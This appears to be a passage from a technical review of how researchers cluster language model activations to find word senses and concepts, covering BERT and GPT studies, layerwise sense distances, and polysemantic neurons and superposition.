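| PolyLM, a model that learns several vectors per word | 73.0 |
| Hierarchical clustering of BERT Large vectors | 71.1 |
| The same, with up to 150 extra sentences per word | 73.6 |
| GPT-4o, asked to sort the sentences by sense | 66.9 |
| Every occurrence in its own cluster | 24.1 |

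The extra sentences, taken from a collection of free textbooks, helped by giving the program more uses to compare. That method tied with the single cluster on the development data but scored 74.0 against its 74.4 on the separate test data. For verbs, which had 2.39 senses on average, clustering BERT Large vectors did slightly better than using one cluster per verb, at 65.8 against 65.7. Mosolova and colleagues also asked two versions of Llama, a family of models from Meta, to sort the sentences, and both did worse than GPT-4o. All three models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

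The result depends partly on the measure. PolyLM scored 33.6 on normalised mutual information, while assigning one cluster to each word scored 28.1. Mosolova and colleagues preferred F-B³ because normalised mutual information does not penalise a program for splitting one sense into several pure clusters. That is a good reason if the clusters are meant to represent senses, but a researcher who only wants clusters that don't mix senses might reasonably accept some unnecessary splits.

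The low scores also don't mean that BERT's vectors lack information about senses. Mosolova and colleagues beat the single-cluster baseline with the help of Wiktionary, a free online dictionary. They used its example sentences to adjust BERT and guide the clustering, and they set the number of clusters for each word to the number of senses Wiktionary lists. Their method scored 76.0 on the test data. Taking the number of clusters from Wiktionary generally worked better than choosing it by silhouette score, so some of the difficulty is in deciding how many senses a word has. Schütze had avoided that decision by setting the number of clusters in advance.

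### Words that come too late

BERT reads in both directions, so all evidence from it concerns vectors that can reflect the whole sentence. In a left-to-right model, the activation for a word can reflect only that word and the text before it. The activation for *bank* is therefore exactly the same, at every layer, in "The bank of the river was muddy" and "The bank of England raised interest rates".

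No clustering method can separate two identical vectors, and a larger model or a different layer would not help. Haber and Poesio had this problem with GPT-2. Their sentences began with "The" and the ambiguous word, so GPT-2 gave *newspaper* the same vector whether the sentence was about a company or a wet sheet of paper. They left GPT-2 out of their analysis. BERT's vectors for the same sentences did not have this problem, even though they were also measured at the ambiguous word.

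The model can still resolve the sense at later words. Its activations at *river* and *muddy* can include information from *bank*, and may then reflect that the sentence is about a riverside. A researcher who collects activations only at *bank* will miss this. The problem is less severe in longer texts, because earlier sentences often reveal the topic, and most severe in short, isolated test sentences, which researchers also find easiest to write.

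A researcher can avoid the problem by putting the informative words first, as in "the muddy bank" and "the local bank", so that a left-to-right model has already processed them when it reaches *bank*. Another solution is to use the activation at a later word or at the end of the sentence, but that activation contains information about more than the ambiguous word, so it is less clear what a cluster of such vectors represents.

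### Senses across the layers

In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) followed ambiguous words through every layer of three left-to-right models. GPT-2 Small has 117 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), Llama-3.2-3B has 3 billion, and Qwen2.5-32B has 32 billion. For each model, they used about 160 pairs of sentences with homonyms and about 90 pairs with words such as *mouse*, whose newer sense developed from an older one.

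They took the activation at the ambiguous word in both sentences and calculated the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine. For homonyms, the typical distances were as follows, with averages for GPT-2 and medians for the other two:

| Model | Layers | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

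In all three models, the two uses were furthest apart in the middle layers and closer in the late ones, although in Qwen the distance rose again at the last layer. Related senses followed the same pattern.

Scott and colleagues also compared what the models would predict after the ambiguous word. They used the logit lens, which converts the activation at any layer directly into next-word probabilities, skipping the remaining layers. They measured the difference between the two sets of probabilities by relative entropy, which Pereira and colleagues had used for clusters of nouns. In GPT-2, relative entropy rose from 2.1 in the early layers to 10.7 in the middle layers and 16.5 in the late ones. The other models showed the same pattern, so the predictions differed most in the layers where the vectors were moving closer together.

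This is possible because the last step from activation to prediction amplifies small differences. The model gives each possible next word a score and turns the scores into probabilities with an exponential function. Suppose there are only two possible words, with scores of 20 and 15 in the first sentence and 15 and 20 in the second. The two lists of scores are nearly identical as measured by their cosine, which is 0.96, but the first word has a probability of 99.3 per cent in the first sentence and 0.7 per cent in the second.

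To test whether the late activations still affect the predictions, Scott and colleagues used activation patching. They ran the model on one sentence, replaced its activation at the ambiguous word with the one from the other sentence, and let the remaining layers run. They then counted how many of the ten most likely next words matched those for the other sentence. For homonyms, 23 to 34 per cent matched after a swap in the early layers, 66 to 79 per cent after one in the middle layers, and at least 95 per cent after one in the late layers.

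The middle-layer swaps are better evidence than the late ones. After the last layer, the prediction following a word depends only on the activation at that word, so a swap there must transfer the whole prediction, whatever the activation contains. After a swap in the middle layers, several later layers could still draw on the original sentence, but they mostly did not undo the swap.

The test also can't show that the transferred information is the word's sense. One pair of sentences was "She broke her arm playing soccer" and "They decided to arm the guards". Different words are likely to follow *arm* simply because it is a noun in one and a verb in the other.

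### Clustering late activations

If senses move closer together in late layers, the choice of layer could change the clusters. In Qwen, a typical pair of homonym uses is 0.63 apart in the middle layers and 0.42 apart in the late ones, so a program that joins any two vectors less than 0.5 apart would join the pair only in the late layers. Scott and colleagues suggest using middle layers, or combining similarity with the model's predictions, but did not test either idea on a clustering task.

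How easily senses can be separated depends on how far apart uses with different senses are compared with uses of the same sense, so a smaller distance between senses doesn't always make them harder to separate. *K*-means assigns vectors by comparing distances, so shrinking all the distances by the same factor wouldn't change the clusters. Suppose two river uses of *bank* are 0.4 apart in a middle layer and 0.1 apart in a late one, while a river use and a money use are 0.6 apart in the middle layer and 0.4 apart in the late one. The two senses are closer together in the late layer but easier to tell apart.

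Scott and colleagues had no pairs of different sentences that used a word in the same sense, so their data can't rule this out. Their control for Llama compared reordered sentences, such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". In the middle layers, the distance between uses of the same word was 0.22 for these sentences and 0.55 for homonyms. Word order alone therefore doesn't explain the distance between homonyms, but the difference in topic between the sentences might account for much of it.

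They also did not correct for anisotropy, the crowding of vectors into similar directions. They cite research that found vectors in left-to-right models most crowded in the middle layers, which would make the peak in distance there more remarkable. But Ethayarajh found GPT-2's vectors especially crowded in its last layers, so at least in that model, some of the fall in distance in the late layers may affect all words and be unrelated to senses.

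In a few of their sentences, the words that indicate the sense also come too late, after the ambiguous word. "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs" are identical up to *pen*, so the distance between the two activations of *pen* is zero at every layer. The published list still marks this pair as used for all three models. Such pairs lower the typical distance throughout the network but can't produce a peak in the middle. In other pairs, the text before the word differs without indicating both senses. Only "The" comes before *bank* in "The bank of the river was muddy", so the distance between this *bank* and the one in "I need to go to the bank to deposit money" can't come from the mention of a river.

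Other studies did find late layers useful. Mosolova and colleagues tried every layer of BERT Large for hierarchical clustering, and the 20th of 24 worked best for all the words together. Haber and Poesio found a wide gap between homonyms and uses in the same sense in the last layer of the same model. BERT may differ from left-to-right models because its last layers don't have to predict the next word. The evidence from Scott and colleagues is therefore a good reason to compare several layers, but not to assume that late ones mix up senses.

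### How context reaches the word

A network brings context into a word's activation through attention heads, components within each layer that gather information from other positions in the text. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied how these heads learn to find the words that show which sense is meant. They used Pythia, a family of left-to-right models whose developers released copies saved at many points during training.

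Rivière and Trott used sentences with an informative word just before an ambiguous noun, as in "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". They measured activations at the noun, when the models had already processed the informative word. They left out verbs because in their data the informative words came after the verb, as in "broke the promise". People had rated how closely related the two uses of the noun in each pair of sentences were, and some pairs used it in the same sense. Rivière and Trott calculated how much of the variation in these ratings the cosine distances between activations could explain.

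In the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, the distances explained 15 per cent of the variation. They explained 52 per cent in a model with 410 million parameters and 60 per cent in the best model, which had 6.9 billion. The corresponding figure for agreement between people was 64 per cent. The best layer in the 410-million-parameter model was the last, which is further evidence against a general rule that middle layers are best.

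Much of the ability appeared suddenly, with performance rising sharply around steps 1,000 and 2,000 of a 143,000-step training run. At about the same time, two attention heads in the third layer of the smallest model began to attend strongly to the informative word, and one came to place 76 per cent of its attention there on average.

Rivière and Trott then changed the sentences to find out what these heads had learned. In phrases such as "friendly sort of lamb", one head still attended to *friendly*, but the other attended mainly to *of*, the word just before *lamb*. It had apparently learned to attend to the previous word, which in the original sentences was also the word that settled the sense. When a verb or another noun settled the sense, mostly different heads attended to it. Some heads in the 410-million-parameter model attended to the informative word in all these arrangements.

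They also disabled the heads by zeroing the weights that direct their attention. In the smallest model, this reduced performance more than disabling other heads in the same layer did, by about a fifth of the original performance. In the larger model, disabling six of the most reliable heads had a very small effect on average and none in the last layer, probably because other heads performed the same function. It is also unclear whether any of these heads specialise in ambiguity, since they might attend to *marinated* just as strongly in "marinated pork", where there is no ambiguity to resolve.

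In *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026) created ambiguity themselves by replacing some of the words in recipes or children's stories with pseudowords, then training small, six-layer versions of GPT-2 on the texts. One artificial homonym, *wintress*, stood for both *winter* and *press*. Other pseudowords combined similar words and worked like a general term for both, such as *papango* for *papaya* and *mango*. In the models they examined most closely, each pseudoword replaced only half the occurrences of the original words, so the models learned the originals too.

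Regneri and colleagues tested whether the models resolved the ambiguity by comparing neutral sentences of the form "This is another wintress, like the other one" with informative ones such as "This is another wintress, like the other winter". They measured how much the informative word moved the activation towards that of the same neutral sentence with *winter* in place of *wintress*. The activation shifted clearly for artificial homonyms, mainly in the middle layers, but hardly at all for the general terms. They concluded that the models resolve ambiguous words but can leave general ones unspecified.

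Regneri and colleagues measured the activation at the end of the sentence because the informative word came after the pseudoword and could not affect the activation at the pseudoword itself. The shift therefore shows that information about *winter* reached the end of the sentence, but it does not show that the model had revised its interpretation of *wintress*. The informative sentence also shares the word *winter* with the comparison sentence, which alone could make their activations more similar. For *papango*, there may have been little room for a shift because *mango* and *papaya* already had similar vectors.

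## Finding concepts by clustering activations

Word sense induction groups the occurrences of one word at a time. To find out which concepts a network has learned, researchers usually cluster the occurrences of all words together, so that a cluster can contain different words with something in common. Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) developed a version of this approach, called latent concept analysis, in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, and several later studies adopted it.

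### From sentences to labelled clusters

Dalvi and colleagues started with 250,000 sentences of news, about five million words. Clustering that many vectors would have taken too much memory, so, by their description, they left out function words, words that occurred only once and words that occurred more than ten times. This left about 210,000 occurrences. The filtering probably removed many ambiguous words, which tend to be frequent.

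They ran the sentences through BERT and recorded the vector of each occurrence at every layer. Where BERT had cut a word into pieces, they averaged the vectors of the pieces. They then clustered each layer separately with a hierarchical method that starts with every occurrence in its own cluster. At each step the program merges the two clusters A and B that have the lowest cost:

cost = (a × b / (a + b)) × |m(A) − m(B)|²

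Here a and b are the numbers of occurrences in the two clusters, and m(A) and m(B) are the clusters' average vectors. The formula gives how much merging the clusters increases the total squared distance between occurrences and the average of their cluster.

The program stopped at 1,000 clusters, so an average cluster had about 210 occurrences. Dalvi and colleagues chose 1,000 by trial and error to avoid both very large clusters and clusters with fewer than five different words. The silhouette score and another standard method for choosing the number of clusters gave unreliable results.

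Three annotators then examined 279 randomly chosen clusters from BERT's last layer, along with the sentences the words came from. They judged 243 (87 per cent) to be meaningful. Agreement between each annotator and the final labels averaged 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Many clusters were quite specific, such as baseball players or places in Germany. Decimal numbers were split between a cluster for percentages and one for sums of money, so "9.6" could be in either, depending on the sentence.

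The annotators could call a cluster meaningful if its words shared a meaning, a grammatical role or just a form, such as beginning with *anti*, so the figure of 87 per cent does not measure how many clusters had a single meaning. Of the 174 different labels they used, 152 concerned meaning, but they were instructed to consider meaning first.

### Word form and meaning across the layers

Labelling every layer by hand would have been expensive, so Dalvi and colleagues compared the clusters with existing categories automatically. A cluster matched a category if at least 90 per cent of its occurrences belonged to it. In the last layer, the matches included these:

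| What the occurrences share | Clusters out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Part of speech | 297 |
| Capitalisation | 229 |
| Semantic tag | 96 |
| WordNet category | 39 |
| Position as first word of a sentence | 35 |
| String of letters | 20 |
| Suffix | 5 |

A cluster could match several categories, so the numbers for each category can't be added together. Few clusters in the last layer depended on spelling, unless we count capitalisation. But capital letters often mark names, and Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022) found in *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* that most clusters with shared capitalisation consisted of names with related meanings.

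Clusters based on a shared string of letters were most common before BERT's first layer and became steadily rarer after that. Clusters based on suffixes peaked in the lower middle layers, perhaps because suffixes carry grammatical information, and clusters based on parts of speech were most common in the middle and upper layers.

Matches with WordNet were highest before the first layer and fell after the middle layers, even though context should make meaning clearer in later layers. The test may partly explain this, because Dalvi and colleagues looked words up in WordNet instead of labelling the sense of each use. A late-layer cluster therefore got no credit for separating the uses of an ambiguous word.

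The influence of spelling depends on the model as well as the layer. Sajjad and colleagues applied the same method to seven models, with ten occurrences of each of 25,000 words. Averaged over all layers, the share of clusters that matched a suffix ranged from 1 per cent in one version of BERT to 25 per cent in XLM-R, a multilingual model. The share whose words had a string of letters in common reached 48 per cent. Multilingual models cut words into smaller pieces because their vocabulary has to cover many languages. Sajjad and colleagues suggest that this is why word form dominates so many of the clusters in these models.

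Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, clustered activations from two newer left-to-right models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and had a language model label the clusters. It classified 45 per cent of Llama's clusters as syntactic and 46 per cent as semantic, compared with 53 and 40 per cent for Qwen. Syntactic clusters remained common through the first half of Llama's layers and the first two thirds of Qwen's. After that, clusters that combined syntax and meaning became more frequent.

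### One word in several clusters

Because these methods cluster occurrences, a word can appear in several clusters even though each occurrence belongs to only one. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (Yu, Dalvi and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the word *trump*. Its uses as a verb and as a name fell into different clusters, and the name uses were divided further, with those referring to towers in one cluster and those referring to families in another.

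The LACOAT method uses such clusters to explain the predictions of text classifiers. It first groups word occurrences from the classifier's training data by their activations. When the classifier labels a new text, LACOAT finds the words that most influenced the decision and assigns each to one of these clusters. If *trump* was influential, the explanation can show whether the model treated it as a verb or a name.

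Clustering occurrences avoids the two main faults of hard clustering by word type, because the verb *trump* is no longer grouped with the names and the word no longer links the two groups. But *trump* is a fairly easy case. The verb and the name differ in grammar and usually in capitalisation, and Dalvi and colleagues found that BERT's last layer groups words by both. *Bank* is an ordinary singular noun in both its money and river senses, so a program has to separate them by meaning alone.

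Rare senses may also be missing from the data. To limit the computation needed for clustering, Yu and colleagues randomly selected 20 occurrences of each word, assuming that no word has more than 20 facets. If a sense accounts for one use in ten, about one in eight such samples will miss it. With ten occurrences per word, as in the study by Sajjad and colleagues, about a third will.

### One cluster for each occurrence

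An occurrence of a word normally has only one sense, but its spelling, grammatical role and position in the sentence can also affect its activation. A hard clustering method puts each occurrence in a single cluster, and the choice of cluster depends largely on whichever property contributes most to the distances between activation vectors.

Suppose an activation is the sum of a part for word form, with length 3, and a part for sense, with length 2. These parts are at right angles to each other, and so are the parts for any two different forms or any two different senses. A money use and a river use of *bank* then differ only in the sense part, so their squared distance is 2² + 2² = 8. A money use of *bank* and a use of *lender* differ only in the form part, so their squared distance is 3² + 3² = 18. If each kind of use occurs equally often, the program will merge the two senses of *bank*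 before it merges *bank* with *lender*. If the lengths are swapped, it will merge the money uses of *bank* with *lender* first.

Grammar, a third property, can outweigh both. If it contributes a part with length 4, a money use of the noun *bank* has a squared distance of 32 from the verb in "bank a cheque", but only 26 from the noun *shore*. The program would treat two nouns with unrelated meanings as more similar than two closely related uses of *bank*. Real activations do not divide so neatly, but the example shows that clusters may not reflect a word's sense even when the network represents it clearly.

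More clusters help only up to a point. If activations vary in word sense and two other independent properties, with ten possible values each, there are 1,000 combinations. With 1,000 clusters, each combination could have its own, but then no cluster would correspond to a single property, and the occurrences of each sense would be spread over 100 clusters. Something similar happened in BERT, where the annotators gave many clusters several labels. One cluster contained people's names that were capitalised and started a sentence. To find BERT's concept of a person's name, one would have to combine several such clusters.

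Graded membership is one way around this. Specht and colleagues used a method that gives each occurrence a degree of membership in every cluster, and these degrees do not have to add up to one. The method leaves out occurrences that fit no cluster well. In a typical layer, it assigned only about 45 per cent of occurrences to a cluster, and coverage was lowest in the later layers. Specht and colleagues used the clusters to compare layers and models, and did not examine ambiguous words. Another option is to describe each activation as a sum of several entries from a learned dictionary, as sparse autoencoders do.

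### Hierarchical clustering, *k*-means and codebooks

Hierarchical clustering has been the usual method in this work, but it compares every pair of occurrences, so doubling the data roughly quadruples the memory it needs. According to Dalvi and colleagues, 200,000 vectors take about 400 gigabytes. *K*-means needs much less memory because it compares each occurrence only with the cluster centres.

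It is less clear which of the two produces better clusters. Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2023), in *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, compared them on versions of BERT that had received extra training to label words by grammar or meaning. A cluster counted as aligned if at least 95 per cent of its words belonged to a single category. With 600 clusters and the same data, *k*-means did better on all three sets of categories:

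| Categories | Hierarchical: aligned clusters | *K*-means: aligned clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 47.8% | 60.2% |
| Detailed grammatical categories | 67.2% | 70.5% |
| Semantic tags | 46.8% | 58.8% |

*K*-means could also process the full part-of-speech data set, which was nearly four times as large, and using all of it raised its share of aligned clusters to 68.3 per cent.

*K*-means tends to produce clusters of similar size. *Recovering the Zipfian Distribution in Unsupervised Term Discovery* (2026) describes this tendency in a related task, discovering recurring words without labels. A few words are very common and most are rare, so clusters of similar size fit them badly. Hierarchical and graph-based methods recovered the words better in all three languages tested. A word's senses are often just as uneven in frequency, so *k*-means might split a frequent sense and merge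 a rare one with something else.

Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, proposed a third method, which learns a codebook of 400 vectors. A small network transforms each activation and replaces the result with the nearest vector in the codebook. A second network then tries to rebuild the original activation from that vector alone. For each activation, training reduces

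|h − ĥ|² + 0.25 × |z − e|²

where h is the activation, ĥ is the rebuilt version, z is the transformed activation and e is the codebook vector that replaces it. Each codebook vector gradually moves towards the average of the transformed activations assigned to it, much like a centre in *k*-means. Every occurrence still gets exactly one codebook vector, so this is another form of hard clustering.

Yu and colleagues compared the codebook with *k*-means and with LACOAT's hierarchical clustering on four models and three tasks: judging film reviews, detecting toxic comments and sorting news by topic. To test whether a cluster reflected something the model used, they took the activation from which the model computes its prediction, removed the component along the cluster's average vector, and measured how much the model's confidence changed. Three language models also ranked the clusters by how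 well they explained each prediction.

| | Hierarchical | *K*-means | Codebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in confidence, 12 settings | 0.333 | 0.308 | 0.339 |
| Settings where the judges ranked it best | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Time for 500,000 activations | did not finish | 7 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Peak memory | 229 GB for 200,000 activations | 17.5 GB for 500,000 | 2.5 GB for 500,000 |

The methods differ greatly in the time and memory they need, although the memory figures are for ordinary memory in the hierarchical method and graphics memory in the other two. Hierarchical clustering already took about three and a half hours for 100,000 activations. The differences in quality are much smaller. About two thirds of the gap in confidence change between *k*-means and the codebook comes from a single setting, BERT on news topics. The judges' preference for the codebook also depends on which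 settings are included. In the nine settings without BERT, hierarchical clustering had an average rank of 1.90 and the codebook 1.93, where 1 is best.

None of the evaluations described above measured how often a cluster mixes different senses of a word, so their results don't show which method best keeps senses apart. The annotators of BERT's clusters could accept a cluster because its words looked alike. Both senses of the noun *bank* fall in the same part-of-speech category. The confidence test used the activation at a position that summarises the whole text, which may not belong to an ordinary word. The judges compared clusters with a prediction, and usually saw only a cluster's most frequent words.

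Dalvi and colleagues present one cluster as an example of gender bias. It contained female roles, such as *Moms*, *Granny* and *Nanny*, along with *housekeeping*, from a sentence that praised welfare staff for their "good housekeeping" after they uncovered errors in benefit payments. But the word means careful administration in that sentence, so BERT or the clustering program may also have failed to separate this sense from the domestic one.

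### Separating each word's senses first

Liétard, Denis and Keller (2024), in *To Word Senses and Beyond*, came closer to measuring the problem by testing whether a program finds better concepts if it divides each word's occurrences before comparing different words. In one of their examples, *trial* can mean a legal process or a test of skill, and *test* shares only the second meaning. A good program should therefore put *trial* in two clusters and *test* in only one of them.

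Liétard and colleagues' two-step method first clusters the occurrences of each word separately, as in word sense induction. It then averages the vectors in each cluster and clusters the averages for all words together. Their one-step alternative clusters all occurrences of all words directly. They tried both methods with *k*-means and with hierarchical clustering, using activations from the middle layers of BERT Large.

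The data were 52,997 occurrences of 1,560 nouns from SemCor, whose WordNet labels covered 3,855 concepts. The clusters of words were scored with BCubed, a measure whose precision falls if a program groups words that share no concept. Only 12 per cent of the concepts appeared in the data with two or more different words, so those concepts were also scored separately. A last test measured how well the final clusters separated the senses of each individual word.

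| Method | Precision, all concepts | F1, all concepts | F1, concepts with synonyms | F1, senses of each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *K*-means, one step | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| *K*-means, two steps | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Hierarchical, one step | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Hierarchical, two steps | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| *K*-means, first step only | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
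| Hierarchical, first step only | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Over all concepts, the two-step method scored clearly higher than the one-step method, mainly because it grouped fewer unrelated words. The two methods scored almost the same on concepts with synonyms, which require a program to join different words. The first step alone also scored highly over all concepts, because it never groups two different words and this is correct for 88 per cent of them. Some of the two-step method's advantage may therefore come from joining fewer words.

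The scores for individual senses are the most relevant to ambiguity. Separating senses first made no difference to the final score with hierarchical clustering and added only 0.02 with *k*-means. The number of clusters a word appeared in correlated slightly less with its number of senses when clustering took two steps (for hierarchical clustering, 0.46 compared with 0.53 for one step). In this test, clustering all occurrences at once kept a word's senses apart about as well as separating them first.

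Liétard and colleagues attribute the gain in precision to averaging. Each occurrence's vector varies with the rest of its sentence, and averaging a group of occurrences removes much of this variation. If the variation is random, averaging 16 occurrences reduces it to a quarter. This can make the groups easier to compare across words, even if the first step did not find the senses very accurately.

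Comparing words also helped to find the senses. Both hierarchical methods that compared words scored higher on senses than the first step alone, and the gain was much larger for *k*-means. When *trial* occurs only a few times, other words can provide more evidence about its senses. If one use of *trial* resembles many uses of *test*, that is a reason to separate it from the legal uses.

Liétard and colleagues checked 123 clusters of two or more words from the two-step hierarchical method and found only about five whose words had no connection in meaning. Many of the others contained related words, such as *dirt*, *sand* and *mud*, instead of synonyms. They also used the clusters to decide whether two uses of a noun had the same sense. The two-step clusters gave the correct answer 59.7 per cent of the time and the one-step clusters 58.8 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

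The sense scores warrant some caution. Mosolova and colleagues point out that the score of 0.80 is a plain average over words, so a noun with ten occurrences counts as much as one with hundreds. Researchers usually give more weight to frequent words. Liétard and colleagues also used labels for a tenth of the concepts to choose their settings, and they do not report a sense score for using a single cluster per word, which was very hard to beat in the tests by Mosolova and colleagues.

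In a two-step method, it is better for the first step to divide a word's uses too finely than too coarsely. The second step can rejoin a sense that was split into two groups, but it cannot separate two senses of *plant* that were put in one group. The average of that group would mix the two senses, as the pooled vectors of the 1990s did. Finer division does make the averages less reliable, because each group is smaller.

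## Polysemantic neurons and the part played by word form

No single label describes a neuron well if it responds to two unrelated things, which causes interpretability researchers the same trouble that *bank* causes a word-clustering program. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) drew attention to such polysemantic neurons in image classifiers. A well-known example responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Nobody has found a feature shared by cats and cars that would explain this, according to AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons*, so the neuron seems to have acquired two unrelated features.

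*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the idea of polysemantic neurons, which is older than the term, to work by Geoffrey Hinton in 1981. It also notes that neuroscientists call the same property of brain cells mixed selectivity. Researchers still disagree about why artificial neurons are polysemantic.

### More features than neurons

The most common explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) starts from the idea that a network represents each feature of its input as a direction. Directions at right angles don't interfere with each other, but a space with *n* dimensions has only *n* of them. If directions can overlap slightly, the number available grows exponentially with *n*.

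Suppose a network stores five features in two dimensions, as directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.31, while non-neighbouring directions have a cosine of −0.81. To check for a feature, the next layer takes the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction. If only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, the layer gets 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. If the layer then subtracts 0.31 from each result and sets anything negative to zero, only feature 1 remains.

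This fails when both neighbours of feature 1 are present but feature 1 is not. Feature 1 then gets 0.62 and each neighbour only 0.19, so after the subtraction the layer detects the absent feature and misses the two present ones. Such errors are tolerable if features are rare. If each feature is present in 10 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, a given pair occurs together in only 1 per cent.

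Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on this task. When features were common, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and did not store the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five in a pentagon.

If we treat the two dimensions as neurons and align feature 1 with the first, that neuron also responds to both neighbours of feature 1, with strength 0.31. A network with more features than neurons can't avoid this sharing. The word vectors of Arora and colleagues similarly had about 2,000 atoms in 300 dimensions. But Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their results for small networks would apply to real ones.

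Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Two features in a two-neuron network might lie at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes. Each neuron then responds to both features, even though there is a dimension for each feature. A list of the things a neuron responds to therefore can't establish superposition. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) argues that to do so, researchers would have to recover more features from the activations than there are dimensions.

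### Sharing a neuron by chance

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman et al., 2024) proposes a second explanation, which can be true alongside the first. A network's weights start out random, so by chance one neuron matches a given feature slightly better than the others. Training strengthens this match. If something also pushes the network to keep few neurons active, the best-matched neuron becomes the only one to represent the feature. If the same neuron happens to be the best match for both dogs and aeroplanes, it can end up representing both, even though other neurons are free.

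*Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report on this work, calculates how often this should happen in a simple network with *n* features and at least as many neurons, *m*. Two given features pick the same neuron with probability 1/*m*, and there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of features. In this network a feature can push its neuron up or down. If two features push the same neuron in the same direction, they interfere, and at least one of them loses it. If they push in opposite directions, the output layer can tell them apart, so both stay. This happens half the time, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about

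n² / (4m)

With 256 features, the formula gives 64 polysemantic neurons in a network of 256 neurons, and still gives four in a network of 4,096. Experiments over this range followed the formula fairly closely. Adding neurons is therefore an inefficient remedy, since the problem can persist until there are roughly as many neurons as the square of the number of features. As another remedy, the report suggests copying a polysemantic neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise and continuing training, in the hope that each copy will keep one feature.

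The result depends on how the network was trained. Each training input contained only one feature, and a reader of the report predicted that the effect would largely disappear if features often occurred together. The researchers agreed that this mattered, but considered the assumption fairly realistic because unrelated features rarely coincide. They also explicitly penalized activations to keep few neurons active, and such a penalty is uncommon in modern networks. However, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Lecomte and colleagues observed the effect in trained models too.

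Homonyms offer a rough parallel. English has no shortage of possible word forms, yet the animal and the club both ended up as *bat*.

### Comparing word form with meaning

Both explanations assume that the neuron responds to different features, not just to an ambiguous word such as *bank*. Ait Hou and Hwa measured how much of the overlap between activations comes from a shared word form.

They selected 407 nouns and verbs from SemCor, the sense-labelled collection that several of the earlier studies used. For each word they chose two clearly different senses, with about ten sentences for each on average. They then paired sentences in four ways, shown here for *plant*:

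| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | two uses of *plant* for a factory | *plant* for a factory and *plant* for flora |
| Different word | *plant* and *works*, both for a factory | *plant* and an unrelated word |

In all nine models, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, neuron activations were on average more alike for the same word in two senses, such as *plant*, than for synonyms, such as *plant* and *works*. The reverse would be expected if meaning mattered more than form. Pairs with the same word and meaning had the highest cosine similarity, followed by the same word with different meanings, then synonyms, then unrelated words.

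To express the size of the effect, Ait Hou and Hwa defined the lexical contribution ratio:

R = (M(same word, different meaning) − M(different word, same meaning)) / (M(same word, same meaning) − M(different word, different meaning))

In LLaMA-2-70B, the largest model, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for pairs that used the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for pairs of synonyms. The difference of 0.041 was 45% of the whole range from unrelated words to identical uses, which was only about 0.09.

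A positive ratio means that form contributes more than meaning, and a ratio of 1 that form contributes everything. If a shared form adds *f* to the cosine and a shared meaning adds *s*, the ratio R is (f − s) / (f + s), whereas form's share of the overlap is f / (f + s), or (1 + R) / 2. A ratio of 0.45 therefore means that form accounts for about 72 per cent of the overlap and meaning for 28 per cent.

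This calculation assumes that the two effects add up. Ait Hou and Hwa tested the assumption and found a deviation below 0.04 in every model. If that figure is in units of cosine, it is small compared with the difference of 0.119 between same-word pairs and synonyms in GPT-2, but not compared with the difference of 0.041 in LLaMA-2-70B.

Synonyms were available for only 251 of the 407 words. A version of the ratio that doesn't need synonyms changed in much the same way across the layers, so the missing words probably don't explain the result.

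### How the ratio changes with depth

The ratio is highest in the first layer and generally falls after that:

| Model | First layer | Lowest value | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| BERT | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| ELECTRA | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The ratio doesn't fall steadily. In ELECTRA, which like BERT processes text in both directions, it reaches its minimum halfway through the layers and then more than doubles. In LLaMA-2-13B it drops to 0.26 by layer 10, climbs to 0.48 by layer 20 and falls again. The ratio stays above zero in every layer of every model.

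Some of the overlap in the left-to-right models must come from sentences in which the words that clarify the ambiguous word's meaning come after it. But this can't explain all of the overlap, because BERT and ELECTRA process the entire sentence and also had positive ratios throughout.

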